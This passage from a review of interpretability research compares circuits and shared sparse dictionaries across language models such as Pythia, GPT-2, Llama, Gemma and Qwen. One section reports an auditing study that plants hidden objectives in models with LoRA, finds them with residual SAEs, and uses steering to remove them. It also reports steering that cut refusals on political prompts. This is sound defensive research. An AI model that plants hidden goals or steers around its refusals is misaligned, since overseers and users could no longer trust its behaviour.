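Tigges and colleagues tested whether circuits also persist during training. The Pythia models suit this well because each has 154 saved checkpoints spread over 300 billion training tokens. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens regardless of model size, just before or as the models learned the task.

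The heads in these roles then changed. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance stayed the same.

To check whether the algorithm also stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step went through the expected type of head. For example, if cutting the inhibition heads' influence on the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.2, and cutting the influence of all earlier heads on them lowers it by 2, the inhibition heads account for 60 per cent of that step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the measured shares remained stable at later checkpoints, above 70 per cent for the final step and generally above 50 per cent for the others.

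This is good evidence that heads can change while the algorithm stays roughly the same, though shares of 50 to 70 per cent mean the models may also reach the answer in other ways. The circuits also differed slightly with model size, since the larger models' circuits included duplicate-token heads and Pythia 160M's did not. Tigges and colleagues caution that all Pythia models share an architecture and training data, and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. The study therefore can't show whether Llama and Gemma use the same algorithm.

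### One circuit for two tasks

Merullo and colleagues also asked whether GPT-2 medium reuses its IOI circuit for a different task. In Colored Objects, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to name the colour of one of them. As in IOI, it has to pick one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

Of the 32 heads that appeared in either circuit, 25 (78 per cent) appeared in both, four only in the IOI circuit, and three only in the Colored Objects circuit. The circuits differed mainly in the middle step. For IOI, inhibition heads turn the movers' attention away from the wrong name, while for Colored Objects, "content gatherer" heads direct it towards the right colour.

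As a contrast, Merullo and colleagues report that the Greater-Than circuit shares only 22 per cent of its components with the Colored Objects circuit and 17 per cent with the IOI circuit. These figures exaggerate the contrast. Nine of the Greater-Than circuit's 18 components are MLPs, which the other two circuits couldn't contain because the researchers patched only attention heads for those tasks. Of the nine attention heads in the Greater-Than circuit, four (44 per cent) are also in the Colored Objects circuit and three (33 per cent) are in the IOI circuit.

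Merullo and colleagues' best evidence comes from an intervention on GPT-2 medium, which answered only 49.6 per cent of the Colored Objects questions correctly. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent and the mover heads attended less to those colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. The intervention requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it isn't a practical fix, but it shows that the inhibition and mover heads work together in the same way on a new task, which an overlap score couldn't show.

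### Small networks that learned different algorithms

Small networks trained on a single arithmetic task don't always learn the same algorithm for it. These networks are much easier to reverse-engineer than language models, which are too complicated for anyone to recover an algorithm completely.

In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups, a generalisation of adding hours on a clock. Every network used the same general method, based on a branch of mathematics called representation theory. But the method has several variants for each group, and which ones a network learned depended on its random seed. These results support the weak form of universality and count against the strong form.

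Zhong and colleagues found a larger difference in the same year. They trained small networks on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The networks placed the numbers around a circle, but they used two different algorithms to add them:

- The "clock" algorithm adds the angles. Starting at 9, it turns by another 5 hours and arrives at 2. This requires multiplication, since cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.
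- The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies on the line through 1 and 7, and so does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2. The network can read the answer from the line.

The algorithms fail on different inputs. The pizza algorithm fails on opposite numbers, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, and every line passes through it. A network that uses this algorithm therefore needs additional circles with the numbers in a different order. Small changes in a network's settings or starting weights determined which algorithm it learned, and some networks used both at once.

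These results show that perfect performance on the same task isn't evidence of a shared algorithm, even when the training data are identical. But these networks did only arithmetic, so the results don't show that Llama and Gemma use different algorithms for IOI.

### Components or neurons

Merullo and colleagues took high overlap between two tasks' circuits as a sign that the tasks use a similar process. Li and Subramani point out that a component could appear in both circuits because the model needs it for everything. They compared circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

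For each prompt, they selected the top 10 per cent of units by attribution score. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of the prompts. They did this with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), and two kinds of unit, whole components and single MLP neurons. The second column below gives the share of a typical prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The third shows how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed than when another task's is.

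| Unit and method | Share in common across prompts (median) | Extra loss from removing own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits were consistent from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to a task. Under EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were specific to their task, except on IOI, where removing the circuit didn't change accuracy at all. However, few neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of Gemma Scope latents behaved much like neuron circuits.

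The component circuits overlap mainly because they consist mostly of MLPs, which made up more than 90 per cent of the EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLPs, so if the circuits for two tasks each contain 23 of them, they must share at least 20. That gives a Jaccard index of at least 20/26, or 0.77, whatever the tasks are. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of those were MLPs.

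This criticism applies less directly to the 78 per cent figure, because Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads. It's a bigger problem for automated comparisons that include MLPs. Two models could appear to use the same early MLPs for IOI simply because they use those MLPs for every task.

The attribution method affects which circuit is found more than the task does. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task in the same model had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. If one team finds a circuit in Llama with EAP-IG and another finds one in Gemma with RelP, a low overlap would be almost no evidence that the models differ.

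### One task can involve several mechanisms

The circuit found also depends on the choice of prompts. Rai and colleagues showed that a single faithful circuit can contain two unrelated mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C and must say what box D contains. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on the mixed prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Most of its edges each belonged to only one of the two separate circuits, so it was a combination of both and not a new, more general mechanism.

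They then looked for the same problem within a single task. They wrote seven variants of IOI, changing the number of people, the sentence structure, or the names (to single letters). They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. In the table, a transfer counts as successful if the circuit does about as well on the new variant as that variant's own circuit.

| Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
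|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| IOI, Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| All four tasks, all models | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Even in GPT-2 small, no two variants of the indirect object identification (IOI) task had circuits that transferred in both directions. The test is strict, because any loss larger than the noise counts as a failure, but some losses were large. In Qwen2.5 7B, the entity-binding circuit for questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

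One-way transfer is harder to interpret because one circuit may contain everything the other needs, or the two mechanisms may only partly overlap. The seven pairs where neither circuit transferred are the best evidence that different mechanisms can perform the same task.

Overlap between circuits poorly predicted whether they would transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all. A researcher comparing IOI circuits in Llama and Gemma would need to use the same sentence variants in both. One who studied two-person sentences in Llama and three-person sentences in Gemma could mistake a difference between variants that exists within each model for a difference between the models.

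### Task, language and model in code

In a July 2026 study of two coding models, Wilam tested each model on both Python and Rust to separate three possible sources of variation. The same concepts had the most dedicated neurons in both models, which Wilam attributes to the task, but those neurons were in different places, which Wilam attributes to the model.

In both models, the share of a concept's active neurons that were specific to that concept was higher in Rust than in Python, by a factor of 2.9 in Qwen2.5-Coder and 2.1 in DeepSeek-Coder. Wilam suggests that Rust's stricter syntax makes its constructs more distinctive. For equivalent constructs, such as loops in Python and loops in Rust, the neuron overlap between the two languages was nearly twice as high in DeepSeek-Coder as in Qwen2.5-Coder.

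The "circuits" in this study are sets of neurons without the connections between them, so they can't show whether two models follow the same steps. The causal evidence comes only from Qwen on Python. Wilam removed the neurons for seven concepts and checked whether this hurt predictions more for real uses of a keyword than for mentions of it in comments or strings. Four concepts passed clearly, two were marginal, and `break` failed. The largest effect was a difference of only about 5 per cent in the probability of the right token.

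A separate test weakens the claim about location, because simple classifiers could tell real uses from mentions with at least 97.6 per cent accuracy at every layer of Qwen. The peak in layers 17 to 19 therefore shows where the strongly active neurons are most specific, not where the model first represents the concept.

### A reported similarity of 52 to 82 per cent

In the preprint *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) report 52 to 82 per cent structural similarity between circuits in three model families, GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. They trained transcoders on each model, built circuits from the transcoders' latents, and matched latents across models by correlated activation. The similarity score is the Jaccard index of the matched edges.

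The range doesn't match the paper's own results, which go from 38 per cent for a pronoun task in GPT-2 and Llama to 82 per cent for modular arithmetic in two sizes of Llama. The highest values also appear to be impossible. A Jaccard index can't be larger than the number of edges in the smaller circuit divided by the number in the larger one, even if the larger circuit contains every edge of the smaller. Using the circuit sizes that Uddin and colleagues report for Llama 7B and 70B gives these limits:

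| Task | Edges, 7B | Edges, 70B | Highest possible index | Reported index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 3,412 | 8,923 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Factual questions | 4,891 | 9,234 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The scores would be possible if one edge in the smaller model could match several in the larger one, or if the comparison used reduced circuits, but the paper mentions neither. It also gives no score for randomly matched latents or for two sets of transcoders trained on the same model. The circuits leave out attention heads, which perform most of the known computation in IOI. These scores shouldn't count as evidence for or against shared circuits.

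### What overlap can show about a shared algorithm

Overlap measures how much two circuits in the same model use the same parts. To compare circuits from different models this way, researchers first need a rule for deciding which parts correspond. If they match heads by function, they already assume some of the similarity they are trying to measure.

Circuits can overlap heavily and still implement different algorithms. In a network with one attention layer and one MLP, the clock and pizza algorithms would both use both parts, so the component overlap would be perfect. The same algorithm can also run on different components, as in Pythia, where different heads took over the same roles during training. Rai and colleagues also cite work by Chen and colleagues in which several circuits with little overlap could each support the same task in one model.

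An overlap score is still useful when compared with the right baselines. An overlap of 0.5 between two models' IOI circuits, after matching, would be notable if the IOI and addition circuits in the same model overlapped by 0.1, but not if they overlapped by 0.56. A second necessary baseline is the overlap between two IOI circuits found in the same model with different prompts, which gives a realistic upper limit.

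To show that Llama and Gemma share the IOI algorithm, a researcher would have to test its steps in each model. If inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John", blocking their signal should increase that attention and lower the logit difference in both models. Tigges and colleagues tested the steps this way in Pythia models of different sizes, and Merullo and colleagues did so for two tasks in GPT-2 medium. Rai and colleagues, and Li and Subramani, studied models from several developers but compared circuits only within each model. None of these studies tested whether models from different developers solve IOI by the same steps.

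## Can several models share one dictionary?

Post-hoc matching starts from separately trained dictionaries, which may differ even when they describe the same model. Researchers can instead train one dictionary on several models at once. Latent 500, for example, is then the same entry for every model, so researchers could label it once and reuse the label. However, training that rewards agreement between models may create some of the agreement that researchers later measure.

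### Crosscoders and their biases

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the usual design, the crosscoder, in 2024. For two models, it has two encoders, two decoders and a single list of latents. Leaving out bias terms, it computes

f = σ((W_enc^A x_A + W_enc^B x_B) / 2)

x̂_A = W_dec^A f

x̂_B = W_dec^B f

Each latent has one activation value and two directions, d_A in model A's space and d_B in model B's, so the models can have different widths. Researchers have mostly used crosscoders for model diffing, which means looking for differences between two models, usually a base model and its fine-tuned version. They compare the lengths of the two directions:

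R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

An R value near 0.5 suggests that both models have the feature, and a value near 1 suggests that only model A has it. In simulations, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) counts a latent as shared if R is between 0.2 and 0.8.

The original crosscoder kept its latents sparse with an L1 penalty, which multiplies each latent's activation by ‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖. Minder and colleagues reported in 2025 that this penalty makes some latents look specific to one model when they aren't. The formula suggests how this can happen. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1, and the feature should add a vector of length 1 to model A's activation and one of length 0.4 to model B's. R should then be 1/1.4, or 0.71, which counts as shared. But for each model, training minimises

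(c − d)² + λd

where c is the correct length, d is the decoder's length and λ is the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at d = c − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, d is 0.5 for model A and 0 for model B. R rises to 1, and the feature looks exclusive to A although B represents it too.

TopK and BatchTopK avoid this shrinkage, but their limit on active latents also favors shared latents. A feature that both models have uses one active latent if the models share a latent for it and two if each has its own, whereas the L1 penalty can be the same in both cases.

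Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found in 2025 that crosscoders also have a bias in the other direction, toward shared latents, because a shared latent reduces the reconstruction error of both models at once. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's simulations, every type of crosscoder learned shared features before those exclusive to one model. The number of shared latents in a crosscoder therefore depends on its design as well as on the models.

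### Lining up the tokens

Differing tokenizers are as much a problem for joint training as for post-hoc matching. Suppose model A splits "Snowfall ended in 1989" into "Snow", "fall", "ended", "in" and "1989", and model B splits it into "Snowfall", "ended", "in", "198" and "9". Both models produce five tokens, but pairing them by position would compare "fall" with "ended".

Jiralerspong and Bricken solve this by matching text. Their algorithm compares the next token from each model. If the two differ, it adds another token to whichever side has less text, and repeats this until both sides spell the same thing:

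| Matched text | Model A | Model B | Activations paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowfall | Snow + fall | Snowfall | "fall" with "Snowfall" |
| ended | ended | ended | "ended" with "ended" |
| in | in | in | "in" with "in" |
| 1989 | 1989 | 198 + 9 | "1989" with "9" |

It keeps only the activation at the last token of each match, because the models haven't processed all of the matched text before that token.

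Ognev and colleagues extended the algorithm to any number of models. With four models, 93 per cent of 4 million matches needed only one token from each model. Failures were rare and tended to involve particular kinds of text, including phrases in Khmer and Lao and 17-digit numbers. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 split these numbers into single digits, so they exceeded the limit of 16 tokens per match. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's tests, more than 99 per cent of texts aligned, and most failures were chats with emoji, unusual quotation marks or other special characters.

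### How SharedSAE works

Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on base models from four developers: Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at a time. It reads the residual stream about 85 per cent of the way through each model. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. Each also has its own activation value for every latent, whereas the models in a crosscoder share one.

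A training step works as follows:

1. Each encoder computes a value for every latent from its own model's activation.
2. SharedSAE divides each model's list of values by the list's length as a vector, adds the four lists, and selects the 128 latents with the highest totals.
3. Each decoder rebuilds its model's activation from that model's original values for the selected latents.
4. Each decoder also rebuilds the activation from the other models' values, rescaled to suit its own model. This cross-reconstruction pushes a latent to respond to the same thing in every model.

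Half of the training steps skip the vote in step 2. Instead, the values of one randomly chosen model determine the 128 latents for all four models. This prepares the dictionary for use when only one model is running.

The division in step 2 matters because activation sizes on these four models differ by three orders of magnitude. Suppose two models share three latents, only one of which can be active. Model A's values are (30, 40, 0) and model B's are (0.12, 0, 0.05). The raw totals are (30.12, 40, 0.05), so latent 2 is selected and model B has no influence on the choice. Dividing each model's values by their Euclidean length, 50 for A and 0.13 for B, gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.92, 0, 0.38). The totals are then (1.52, 0.8, 0.38), so latent 1 is selected. In a trial without this step, Gemma had 93 per cent of the influence over which latents were selected, Qwen had 7 per cent, and Llama and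 OLMo had essentially none.

Training with one model selecting was just as necessary. In short runs without it, the dictionary explained 0.155 of Gemma's variance when Gemma ran alone, compared with 0.727 in runs with it.

### Comparison with separate SAEs, USAE and SPARC

Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with separate SAEs of the same size and with two earlier shared dictionaries, USAE and SPARC, which other researchers had designed for vision and multimodal models. In USAE, one randomly chosen model encodes each batch and all models decode it. SPARC uses joint selection and cross-reconstruction, like SharedSAE, but it first scales every activation to length one and never trains a model to select alone.

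In the table, "joint" means the activations of all four models together determine which latents are active, and "alone" means each model's own activations determine this. The correlations are between the same latent's values in two models, except in the first row, where they are between each latent and its best match in another model's SAE.

| Method | Mean variance explained, alone | Gemma 3 only | Median correlation, joint | Median correlation, alone |
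|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.831 | 0.868 | – | 0.428 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.821 | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.787 | – | 0.000 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.251 | 0.937 | 0.000 |

SharedSAE explains 96.6 per cent as much variance as the separate SAEs. The 1.8-fold gain in correlation mentioned earlier is an increase from 0.428 to 0.785. Sharing worsens reconstruction for Qwen3 more than the averages suggest. Replacing Qwen3's activations with SharedSAE's reconstructions changed its next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.309, compared with 0.186 for reconstructions from its own SAE (0 would mean no change).

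The comparison with USAE and SPARC is uneven. The correlations come from a USAE trained for 32 passes through the data and a SPARC trained for only 8, while SharedSAE trained until its score levelled off. The USAE was also a reimplementation, because its developers had released no code.

SPARC's models select many of the same latents, even though their overall median correlation is zero. On a typical token, all four models share 49 of their 128 selected latents, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. Gemma uses only about a quarter of SPARC's dictionary, so model pairs that include Gemma are compared on this frequently used core, where correlations are 0.74 to 0.77. The other pairs also include thousands of rarely active latents that don't agree, which bring the overall median down to zero.

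The separate SAEs also help answer an earlier question, because the four models have different developers. When Ognev and colleagues matched two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different seeds, the median best correlation was 0.77. Between models, the median was 0.40 to 0.51, depending on the pair. This drop is much larger than the one between Pythia and Mamba, which shared their training data. The within-model figure comes from a single pair of SAEs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

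### Adding a model to a finished dictionary

A shared dictionary would save more work if new models could join without retraining it. To add a model to SharedSAE, Ognev and colleagues train only a new encoder and decoder for it and keep the rest fixed. The new encoder learns to work with the latents that the original models select, and for half of the training steps it selects latents itself.

They first left out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, and attached the missing model. Used alone, the attached models reached 97.9 per cent of the variance explained by their own SAEs on average. Each took less than an hour on one GPU. Three more models then joined the full dictionary:

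| Attached model | Why it is a different test | Variance explained, relative to its own SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | Uses linear attention in three of every four layers | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Chat model | 100.6% |
| Hunyuan 1.8B | From a developer outside the original four | 101.0% |

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, attach a new model to a shared dictionary with only a linear decoder. They trained two dictionaries, which they call atlases, using five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each atlas was trained on a panel of four models and left out the fifth. The latent values always come from the panel models' activations, and the new decoder uses them to predict the fifth model's activations. An auditor therefore has to run all four panel models alongside the new one.

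The table shows each model's FVU:

| Model | Atlas without Mistral | Atlas without Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 (held out) | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.73 (held out) |

Wu and Che interpret a held-out model's FVU as a measure of how much of the model lies outside the panel, and they single out Qwen. But holding a model out raises FVU by similar amounts for Mistral (0.24) and Qwen (0.20). Qwen's held-out FVU is higher mainly because the atlas reconstructs Qwen badly even when it belongs to the panel. The two models differ more in how holding them out affects predictions. Qwen's KL divergence rose from about 0.18 to 1.25 when it was held out, while Mistral's was 0.43, within the range of the panel models.

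A high held-out FVU also doesn't show that a model has features the panel lacks. The new model has no encoder, so the atlas can't detect when it activates a familiar feature on a different token. When Ognev and colleagues attached Gemma 3 to their own dictionary with only a decoder, the dictionary explained 80 per cent as much variance as Gemma 3's own SAE, and adding an encoder raised this to 98 per cent. The existing latents could therefore capture most of what the decoder alone missed.

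### Searching what the atlas misses

Wu and Che trained another SAE on the residual, the part of the new model's activations that the atlas does not reconstruct. To test it, they used LoRA to plant three hidden objectives in Mistral and Qwen: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then ranked the residual latents by how much more active they were on answers with the planted behaviour than on ordinary answers.

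The top-ranked latent corresponded to the planted objective in all six runs (three seeds for each model). On Mistral, the best relevant latent ranked 12th on average in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder. Steering against the top six residual directions during generation reduced the planted behaviour from 100 per cent of answers to none, although the answers could become generic.

The residual SAE has an advantage in the ranking test that is unrelated to the atlas. For the dessert brand in Mistral, it was trained on about 17,000 tokens from the test transcripts, almost 10,000 of them from answers to prompts that trigger the behaviour. The two baselines were trained on 400 million tokens, presumably of general text, in which dessert promotion would be rare. A fairer baseline would be an SAE trained on the same transcripts without subtracting the atlas's reconstruction. The ranking also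 depends on knowing which prompts trigger the objective, and an auditor looking for an unknown objective wouldn't know this.

The residual of the unmodified Qwen contained a group of latents about emergency powers, media suspension and law-and-order arguments. Steering against them reduced refusals on one set of political prompts from 100 to 64 per cent and reduced law-and-order framing on another set from 100 to 42 per cent. It had essentially no effect on answers about mathematics, code, recipes and weather. Wu and Che stress that this finding depends on the panel, which had no other Chinese model. With a different panel, the same latents might have been in the atlas instead of the residual.

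### Searching for differences directly

Jiralerspong and Bricken built the search for differences into the crosscoder itself. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves 5 per cent of its 131,072 latents for model A and 5 per cent for model B. A reserved latent can help reconstruct only its own model, so it has no incentive to become shared. They trained it on 100 million aligned positions, half from web pages and half from chats, for two pairs of models:

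| Pair | Latent found | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B | Qwen: alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | More propaganda-like answers, or more truthful ones when subtracted |
| | Llama: American exceptionalism | Assertions of American superiority |
| GPT-OSS 20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek: alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | As in Qwen |
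| | GPT-OSS: copyright refusal | Refuses a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds; when subtracted, attempts protected texts but mostly invents them |
| | GPT-OSS: ChatGPT identity | Claims to be ChatGPT |

They were already looking for political latents because of earlier research, but the copyright latent was a surprise.

A latent's place in a reserved section isn't evidence that it is exclusive. Two identical copies of Llama would also end up with about 13,000 "exclusive" latents, because the design sets the number in advance. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested exclusivity without the crosscoder. They fitted a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer each latent's direction, and steered both models. Claude Opus 4.1 then rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, and the main latents in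 the table all scored 5, the maximum. In a further test on 30 prompts, steering for American exceptionalism strongly affected Llama, but Qwen stayed at the bottom of the rating scale.

A score of 5 can also mean that the transfer failed. One published example is a latent for floating islands. At high strength, it made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while Qwen repeated variations on "the user is the user". The judge gave the lowest similarity rating, so the latent counts as highly exclusive to Llama. But Qwen's output had broken down, so the rating is weak evidence about whether Qwen represents floating islands. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only that the other model has no direct linear counterpart to an exclusive latent's direction, not that it lacks the concept.

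They also report that most latents in the reserved sections don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screening step. The results depend partly on the seed. The Communist Party latent appeared in all five training runs. The American exceptionalism latent appeared in both runs with smaller reserved sections, but in only two of the three runs with 5 per cent reserved. Narrower latents, such as one for the political status of Hong Kong, were less reliable.

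### Does joint training create the agreement?

SharedSAE's high correlations could be circular, because joint selection makes the same latents active in every model by definition and cross-reconstruction trains their values to match. SPARC shows how misleading joint selection can be, since its median correlation drops from 0.937 to zero when each model selects its own latents.

In a shorter training run without cross-reconstruction, the median correlation fell from 0.874 to 0.698, and the overlap between the 50 tokens that most activate a latent in each model fell from 20 to 10. Each model's own reconstruction barely changed. So dictionaries can explain the activations equally well but differ a lot in how similar they make the models look.

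Having each model select latents alone, on text held out from training, removes the first kind of circularity. Each encoder then receives only its own model's activations, so the correlation of 0.785 must come from information both models contain. Randomly reassigned latents correlate at about zero. The median correlation on Wikipedia text was still 0.72, so the result isn't limited to the educational web pages used for training.

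These controls don't remove the second kind. The encoders agree on new text partly because training selected for directions that agree. A high correlation shows that such directions exist in all four models, but not that an SAE trained on one model alone would find them or that the model uses them.

Ognev and colleagues argue that attaching new models answers this objection, since a held-out model had no influence on the dictionary. The attached models' correlations were as high as those of the original four. But this answers the objection only partly, because the new encoder still trained on latents that the original models had selected.

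Tests of properties that training never rewarded are more convincing. Ognev and colleagues labelled 90 latents separately for each model, using the texts that activated them most in that model, and 88 had the same meaning in all four models. Most of the 90 had broad use and high correlations, so the result may not hold for the whole dictionary. In a broader sample of 100 latents, a shared label clearly described the latent's activity in a given model only 10.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than for separate SAEs.

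Steering tests whether a shared latent also has similar effects across models. When Ognev and colleagues steered with 12 labelled latents at their natural strength, the share of texts containing the intended concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Random latents changed that share by at most 4 points. At double the strength, latents for geological strata and for writing in capital letters worked in all four models, while latents that detect single words, such as month names, worked in none. Of the 30 words that a latent promoted most in one model, a median of 19 per cent were also among the top 30 in another, compared with none for mismatched latents, so the overlap is well above chance but the effects are far from the same.

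Jiralerspong and Bricken have similar evidence for their shared latents. They took a sycophancy direction that other methods had found in Llama and identified the ten shared latents whose Llama directions were closest to it. A weighted average of those latents' Qwen directions made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way.

Ognev and colleagues don't report a control with a randomly initialised model, which would show how much of the agreement comes from the shared text alone. Fewer than 2 per cent of SharedSAE's latents respond to only one token, so the text is less likely to explain most of the agreement.

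Joint dictionaries also can't be used to measure how much two models have in common. Ognev and colleagues checked the least correlated latents that seemed specific to one model and were left with 24 of 32,768 that responded in only one, 21 of them in Gemma. Jiralerspong and Bricken fixed the share of exclusive latents at 10 per cent in their design. Both numbers mostly reflect what the training objective encourages or requires.

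The evidence that one dictionary can work for models from different developers, and for each model on its own, comes from English text and models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, mostly at one depth. The only chat model among them was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, whose base version had helped train the dictionary. The other two methods have been used on models of up to 9 and 20 billion parameters, but an atlas needs every model in its panel running, and the crosscoders compared only two models at a time. None of the three studies tested a model close in size to the largest open-weight models.

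## Can findings on closed models be checked on open ones?

Some of the best-known interpretability findings are about closed models such as Claude and GPT-4, whose activations outsiders normally can't read. To check one of these findings, an outside researcher has to look for it in an open model such as Gemma or Qwen. If it turns up, the original result becomes more credible and looks less like a quirk of one model. If it doesn't, the original result may be wrong, the models may differ, or the researcher's tools may differ from the developer's.

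A replication can also succeed in a weaker sense, where the method runs on the new model and produces sensible output but the original finding doesn't recur.

### What the developers released

In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one on GPT-4. Both companies published descriptions of latents and examples of text that activates them, but they kept the models and these SAEs private. OpenAI did release its training code and a set of SAEs for GPT-2. Outsiders can use these to check the training method, but not to find out which latents GPT-4 has. Even the GPT-4 SAE would be of little use without the model, because it needs GPT-4's activations as input.

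In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from a prompt to its next token. A companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku's weights stayed private, but participants in the Anthropic Fellows program released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that builds the same kind of graph for open models.

### How an attribution graph works

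The method first replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders to create a "replacement model" made of sparse latents. It then builds a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the latents active on that prompt, and the most likely next tokens. Error nodes represent what the transcoders fail to reproduce. An edge measures how much one node adds to another's input on that prompt.

Suppose that, on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", a "Texas" latent has an activation of 3 and connects to a "say Austin" latent with strength 0.5, while a "Dallas" latent has an activation of 4 and connects to it with strength 0.2. They contribute 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so about two thirds of this input comes through the intermediate step, Texas, and one third comes directly from Dallas. Researchers prune the weakest nodes and edges, then test the remaining paths by changing latents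 and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), in which a latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The first version of circuit-tracer used per-layer transcoders (PLTs), including those from Gemma Scope. Each PLT latent writes to a single layer. The open replications therefore began with both a different language model and a different replacement model.

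### What recurred in smaller models

*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (August 2025), by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, reviewed the replications. By then the method ran on models from several developers, since circuit-tracer supported Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 4B. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Its interface also lets users intervene on a graph's latents, according to *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, 2025).

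Two-step reasoning is the finding that recurs most clearly. On the Dallas prompt, Gemma 2 2B activated "Texas" latents and then "say Austin" latents, and it also had shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues say that the replications have reproduced many of the original findings, but the examples they give don't include two of the most striking ones from Haiku, planning ahead and the mechanism that inhibits hallucinations. They write that behaviours and mechanisms in small models are often less exciting. Small models may lack the Haiku mechanisms, or researchers may not have looked for them in the right way.

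Some of the other results are new findings rather than replications. Llama 3.2 1B has latents that track where a clause ends, and it uses them to interpret fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". Changing those latents changes how the model continues the sentence.

Researchers already knew a circuit for GPT-2's Greater-Than task. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used CLTs to study the same task and found interpretable latents for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". One was active only when the year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. These results differ somewhat from the earlier circuit, even though the model and the task are the same. A difference between a graph for Haiku and a graph for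 Gemma could therefore also come from the method.

### When the tool produces the finding

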